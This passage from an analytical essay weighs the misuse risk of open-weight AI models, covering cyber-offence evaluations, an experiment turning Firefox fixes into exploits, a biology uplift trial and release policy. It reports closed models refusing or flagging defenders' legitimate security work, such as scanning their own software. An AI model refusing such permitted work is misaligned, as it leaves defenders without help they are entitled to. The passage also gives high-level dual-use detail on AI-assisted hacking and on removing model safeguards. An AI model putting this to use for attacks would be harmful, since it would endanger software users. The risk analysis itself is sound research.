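A state-backed group can tolerate these drawbacks more easily. Google suspects that UNC6508, a hacking group with links to China, broke into cloud systems and used them to run an open-weight model, which hid its activity from AI companies. The Chinese unit that harassed dissidents online also experimented with open-weight models. Neither case shows that the open-weight model made the operation more successful. But offenders who run a model on their own hardware leave even less evidence, so open-weight misuse is probably more common than the few known cases suggest.

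Offenders' preference for closed models may not last. The forum users' complaints about open models date from July 2026 at the latest, and the Dread material ends in January. Refusals and short-lived jailbreaks deter beginners partly because the unrestricted alternatives are worse. Once an open model is good enough for a particular crime and runs on cheap hardware, a refusal from ChatGPT will do little to prevent that crime.

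## Does the record show that open-weight AI will be misused only marginally?

People who expect open-weight models to add little harm often point to the record of earlier free tools. Their argument has four premises:

1. People misused earlier freely available capabilities less than many had feared.
2. Access to those capabilities was not what limited the misuse.
3. An open-weight model mainly supplies more of what was already free.
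4. The other limits, such as motive, cash-out and the risk of arrest, will hold.

The argument needs all four premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8⁴). If any is false, the conclusion could still be right for other reasons, but the record would not support it.

### How people chose the reassuring cases

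Gun blueprints, leaked malware and darknet markets became standard examples because they frightened people. A list chosen this way will contain many false alarms even if experts are right on average. Suppose experts overestimate the harm from half of all new tools and underestimate it for the other half. The tools with the most alarming forecasts, which are the ones people remember, will mostly come from the overestimated half.

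The list also leaves out tools that few people feared. Hardly anyone in 2009 thought of bitcoin as a tool for extortion, but it later helped ransomware grow into an industry. The record would look even worse if it included the Kia and Hyundai videos, or the image models that people use to make sexual pictures of classmates.

The most dangerous capabilities are missing from the record for a different reason. Governments keep detailed nuclear weapon designs secret and restrict access to dangerous pathogens. The record of free tools therefore mostly covers what officials tolerated or could not stop, and is weak evidence about anything they would have restricted if they could.

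Defenders of the argument can reply that the exceptions follow a pattern. Misuse grew when a free tool removed the last hard step, as in the car thefts, and stayed small when other hard steps remained. Most of the cases fit this explanation. But if it is right, counting false alarms is not enough to reassure people about open-weight models, and defenders also have to show which hard steps remain.

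### The first months of GLM-5.3

Open-weight models also have their own short record. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it considered so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A month after the release, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the model significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they said it could also help defenders. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected defenders, managed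 56. Blanco also relays a reply from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

A month with no known serious attack is weak evidence, however. If the model led to one serious attack every three months on average, the chance of seeing none in the first month would still be about 70% (e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72). Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had warned against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

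The wave of serious software flaws that included PHP2Shell came later in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, returned to the question but saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, observed that there had been no major damage because well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, but added that "we are playing on borrowed time". None of this is strong evidence against open weights in particular, because the researchers who found the PHP flaws had used closed models.

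### Was access the limit?

In many of the earlier cases, harm was limited even though the tool was widely available. Bank thieves had far more passwords than they had money mules to move the stolen money, and Mirai's operators competed to infect the same devices. But access clearly mattered in other cases. Suicides fell in Britain when household gas stopped being lethal, and thefts of Kias rose when people learned how to steal them.

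Access can mean getting a tool, as when someone downloads malware, or getting skilled labour, as when a gang recruits a hacker who can adapt tools, notice mistakes and try again. The record mostly covers free tools. Skilled labour has never been free, so the record cannot show how much more crime there would be if it were.

The best reply is that a shortage of skilled labour does not limit the most capable criminals either. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. Saxe adds that AI which helps attackers deceive people has been widely available for a few years and has not revolutionised their operations.

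This is a good argument about the best teams, but most would-be offenders do not belong to one. An article in Lawfare describes one hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The article concludes that open-weight models speed up experts but cannot yet run a whole campaign on their own. If that is right, open-weight models increase the output of people who already have some skill more than they create new hackers.

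### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Several groups measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, both from Chinese companies, in mid-2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar result for one of the two models. Barry published another estimate for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

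| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The groups used different tests, so these figures do not show that the lag grew between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability when closed models improve quickly, so six months can separate a model that gets stuck from one that succeeds. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11.

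Closed models have since gone much further. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a harder network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

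A real company would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which nobody was defending. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its safeguards. Still, if open models stay six to seven months behind, an open model with similar abilities would appear around May or June 2027. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

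Open models also refuse less. In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI tested the open model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Stricter training would have limited effect, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

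### Attacking Firefox before the fix arrives

An experiment at Epoch AI shows that an open model can already attack real software, not only a simulated company. Mozilla publishes the code for its Firefox browser's security fixes some time before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, asked GLM-5.3 to work out the flaws from those fixes and attack the current version of Firefox. For each of six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it.

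Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12. It had to combine several flaws because one was not enough to get past Firefox's protections. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a previously unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since fixed.

The researchers spent more than $100,000 developing these attacks, including the work of building a realistic test environment, or at least $17,000 for each version of Firefox. Attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed despite similar spending. But anyone who built such a setup could share it or rent it out, and later users would then pay only the running cost. Packaged malware similarly spared later users the cost of developing their own.

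The experiment counts against the idea that open models only supply more of what was already freely available. Attackers could always read the published fixes, but few had the expertise to turn them into an attack within days. The experiment did not test whether criminals could profit from the stolen files.

### What a model can do at each step

A gun blueprint gives everyone the same help with one step toward misuse, while an AI agent can work on several steps and respond when something goes wrong. An agent can also supply labour, persuasion and some of the logistics, which no blueprint can. The table shows the extent of these differences.

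| Step | What a model can do itself | What it can only help with | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to do harm | – | Making the act easy enough to tempt more people | A person's own motive |
| Obtaining the tool | Write code and find software flaws | Finding suppliers of physical parts | Making restricted materials available |
| Making it work | Test and repair software | Troubleshooting physical work | The user's manual skill |
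| Reaching victims | Write messages and hold conversations | Building trusted accounts and an audience | People's limited attention |
| Collecting money | Negotiate with a victim and keep records | Planning how to launder the money | Banks' power to freeze or reverse payments |
| Avoiding arrest | – | Hiding traces and covering mistakes | Whether a country protects the offender |

The boundaries can move. For example, a model with access to online accounts could recruit money mules by message, but each mule would still need a bank account that passes the bank's checks.

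Labour may be the most important thing open-weight AI adds, because many crimes stay small when each victim needs a lot of attention. Saxe expects that specially trained open models could run long investment and romance scams with very little human supervision (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). A fraudster could then target more of the lucrative victims, as well as people who would bring in too little money to cover the cost of a human worker.

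Help with several hurdles matters most to people who must clear every one themselves. In the earlier invented example of a lone attacker with four hurdles, a tool that guaranteed success at the first doubled the number of successes from ten to 20 per 1,000 people who tried. If a model instead made success at each hurdle one and a half times as likely, the number would rise from ten to about 51 without any single hurdle becoming easy, because the improvements multiply (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

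A fraud gang that is short of mules might gain much less, unless it moves the workers it no longer needs to recruiting them.

The best evidence that open models are still mostly a substitute for existing tools comes from studies of forums, where users rarely discussed agents that handle a crime's logistics. But those studies include little or nothing from after GLM-5.3 came out. "Mainly more of what was already free" is a better description of what most offenders have done with AI so far than of what the newest open models can do.

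### The biology trial

The need for physical work should be one of the most reliable limits on misuse, because a model cannot pass on manual skill in a conversation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this, a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

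All participants could use the internet. A random half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
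| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in completion was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could detect only a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about 0.25 to 2.6 times the internet group's success rate.

The group with AI did better on other measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

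The models caused some of the difficulties, often by giving wrong genetic sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, though the improvements might not help as much with handling equipment.

The trial tested mid-2025 models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average overall lag of open models at four months as of May 2026, so by then anyone could download a better model than those in the trial. The trial is therefore good evidence that skill limited novices in 2025 and weaker evidence about novices today. It also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, or a group whose members can teach each other.

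Even a modest increase in attackers' success rate could matter. Multiplying it by 1.4 would add little harm from a crime whose worst cases are small, but a few attacks are far larger than most, and one success with a dangerous pathogen could outweigh many failures.

### Will the other limits hold?

Lack of motive should remain a strong limit on mass killing, as should the difficulty of cashing out on bank theft. Limits that depend on a shortage of labour or digital skill look less secure, because models can supply both. Some limits may also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI, as the difficulty of collecting ransoms did after bitcoin appeared. Several never protected people from offenders who aren't seeking money, such as those who want to humiliate a classmate.

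Some people expect defenders to limit the misuse of open models by using better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast AI 2027, has suggested that far more capable closed systems would probably discover a terrorist group using an open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from early 2026, replies that such detection would require surveillance of AI users worldwide, which no country could impose alone. Defenders can use better models without surveillance, for instance to find flaws in their own software, but this helps less against a biological attack.

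The record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. There is good reason to expect misuse to grow slowly where money or physical work remains the bottleneck, but much less reason to expect this for crimes in which software, conversation or labour was the last major obstacle.

### Marginal risk as a test for releases

Instead of predicting all misuse in advance, a developer can ask what one release would add. In 2024, when open models were much weaker, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six questions for estimating this marginal risk:

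1. What exactly is the threat?
2. How much of this harm would happen without open models?
3. How well do existing defences work against it?
4. What evidence shows that open models add to it?
5. How easily could defenders deal with the addition?
6. Which assumptions does the answer depend on?

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found that the research of the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. It criticized alarming studies that had, for example, shown that a model could give dangerous information but had not checked whether a web search would give it too.

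OpenAI later applied a test of this kind to gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. To estimate what a determined misuser could do with the model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its "High" risk level in both areas, though they may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. The researchers concluded that the release would cause limited "net new harm".

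Testing a deliberately misused version is an improvement because it does not assume that downloaded models keep their safeguards. The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared its model with "a moving target" and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

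Small increases in harm can also accumulate. Suppose every new model allows 5% more harm than the tools already available, and everyone agrees that a 5% increase is acceptable. Every release would then pass the test, but harm would be 63% higher after 10 releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and 165% higher after 20.

Developers can reasonably reply that if a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months, withholding their own prevents at most three months of extra misuse. But when all developers reason this way, each release helps justify the next. A government that can influence all of them should instead ask how much misuse the whole series of releases adds compared with the level at a fixed date. It could then limit the total increase as well as the increase from each release.

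Comparing an open model with closed ones can also mislead. The developer of a closed model can monitor and suspend users, so an open model can add harm even if a closed model is equally or more capable.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models have large benefits. AISI notes that organisations can run them privately, without sending data to the developer, and that nobody can later change or withdraw the model they depend on. They also cost less. An attempt on AISI's 32-step network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But low prices help attackers as well as defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that open models spread power more widely and let independent researchers study models close to the best available.

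Defenders sometimes need an open model because closed models' refusals, which are meant to stop attackers, can also leave defenders without help in an emergency. In 2026 OpenAI accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence after closed models had failed to help. The article also describes a similar case, in which Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan the author's own team's software for security problems.

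Saxe also points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. They can use a model to find flaws before releasing a program. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues more generally that openness makes a technology safer by letting people examine it.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the defensive benefit is overstated. Papadatos told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. The difference in speed matters because discovering a flaw helps defenders only after someone has fixed it and the fix has reached users.

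Much of the defensive benefit does not require open weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out useless reports. But such programmes reach only the organisations that a developer selects. A small company that isn't selected benefits only when someone fixes the software it uses. Saxe proposes making strong closed models widely available, with monitoring, and releasing more open models too.

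### What each diagnosis implies for policy

The right policy depends on which step is the bottleneck.

| If misuse depends mainly on | The policy that follows | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a capable model | Withhold the weights | Another developer may release a similar model |
| How much time defenders have | Release in stages, or to verified users first | The protection ends once the weights are public |
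| A later step with few suppliers | Act on payments, platforms, hosting or DNA orders | Offenders may switch, or may not need that step |
| Targets that are easy to attack | Fix flaws and update faster | Many owners update late |

Withholding the weights makes most sense for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, because nobody can reverse a release. It keeps those abilities from the public only if every developer with a comparable model holds back, including those in other countries, but a partial agreement can still delay access. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

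Developers can also try to release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which removing certain documents from the training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another version of this approach did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering may suit biology better than hacking, because people defending against hacking need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

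Tiered release sets stricter conditions for more capable models. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would let more researchers study a model, but a single leak would make it public for good. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai instead worked with vetted security partners for two weeks and then published the weights.

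Controls outside the model work no matter which model an offender uses, or whether they use one at all. Banks can delay suspicious transfers, which helps against fraud but not against sexual images. Platforms can remove fake accounts and images, and app stores can refuse "undressing" apps. Hosting companies can check who rents the powerful computers that large open models need. This last control may weaken, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that can run on a home graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier.

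In biology, the most promising place to limit misuse is the supply of made-to-order DNA. Companies that produce it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check suspicious customers. Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening as AI reduces the expertise needed. But a determined buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen, just as spammers can look for another bank to process their payments.

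For hacking, faster updates address the weakness that the Firefox experiment exposed. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public a week before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw it reveals, the attacker has five days to use the exploit. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which removes most of that time without slowing anyone's work.

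Governments are starting to plan for attackers to get these abilities. In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare. Risky Business News, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

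Limits on release and outside control points support each other, because a delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it. Two weeks is enough time for two Firefox updates but not for a hospital to replace old equipment. Even the six or seven months that open models now lag behind may be too short for that.
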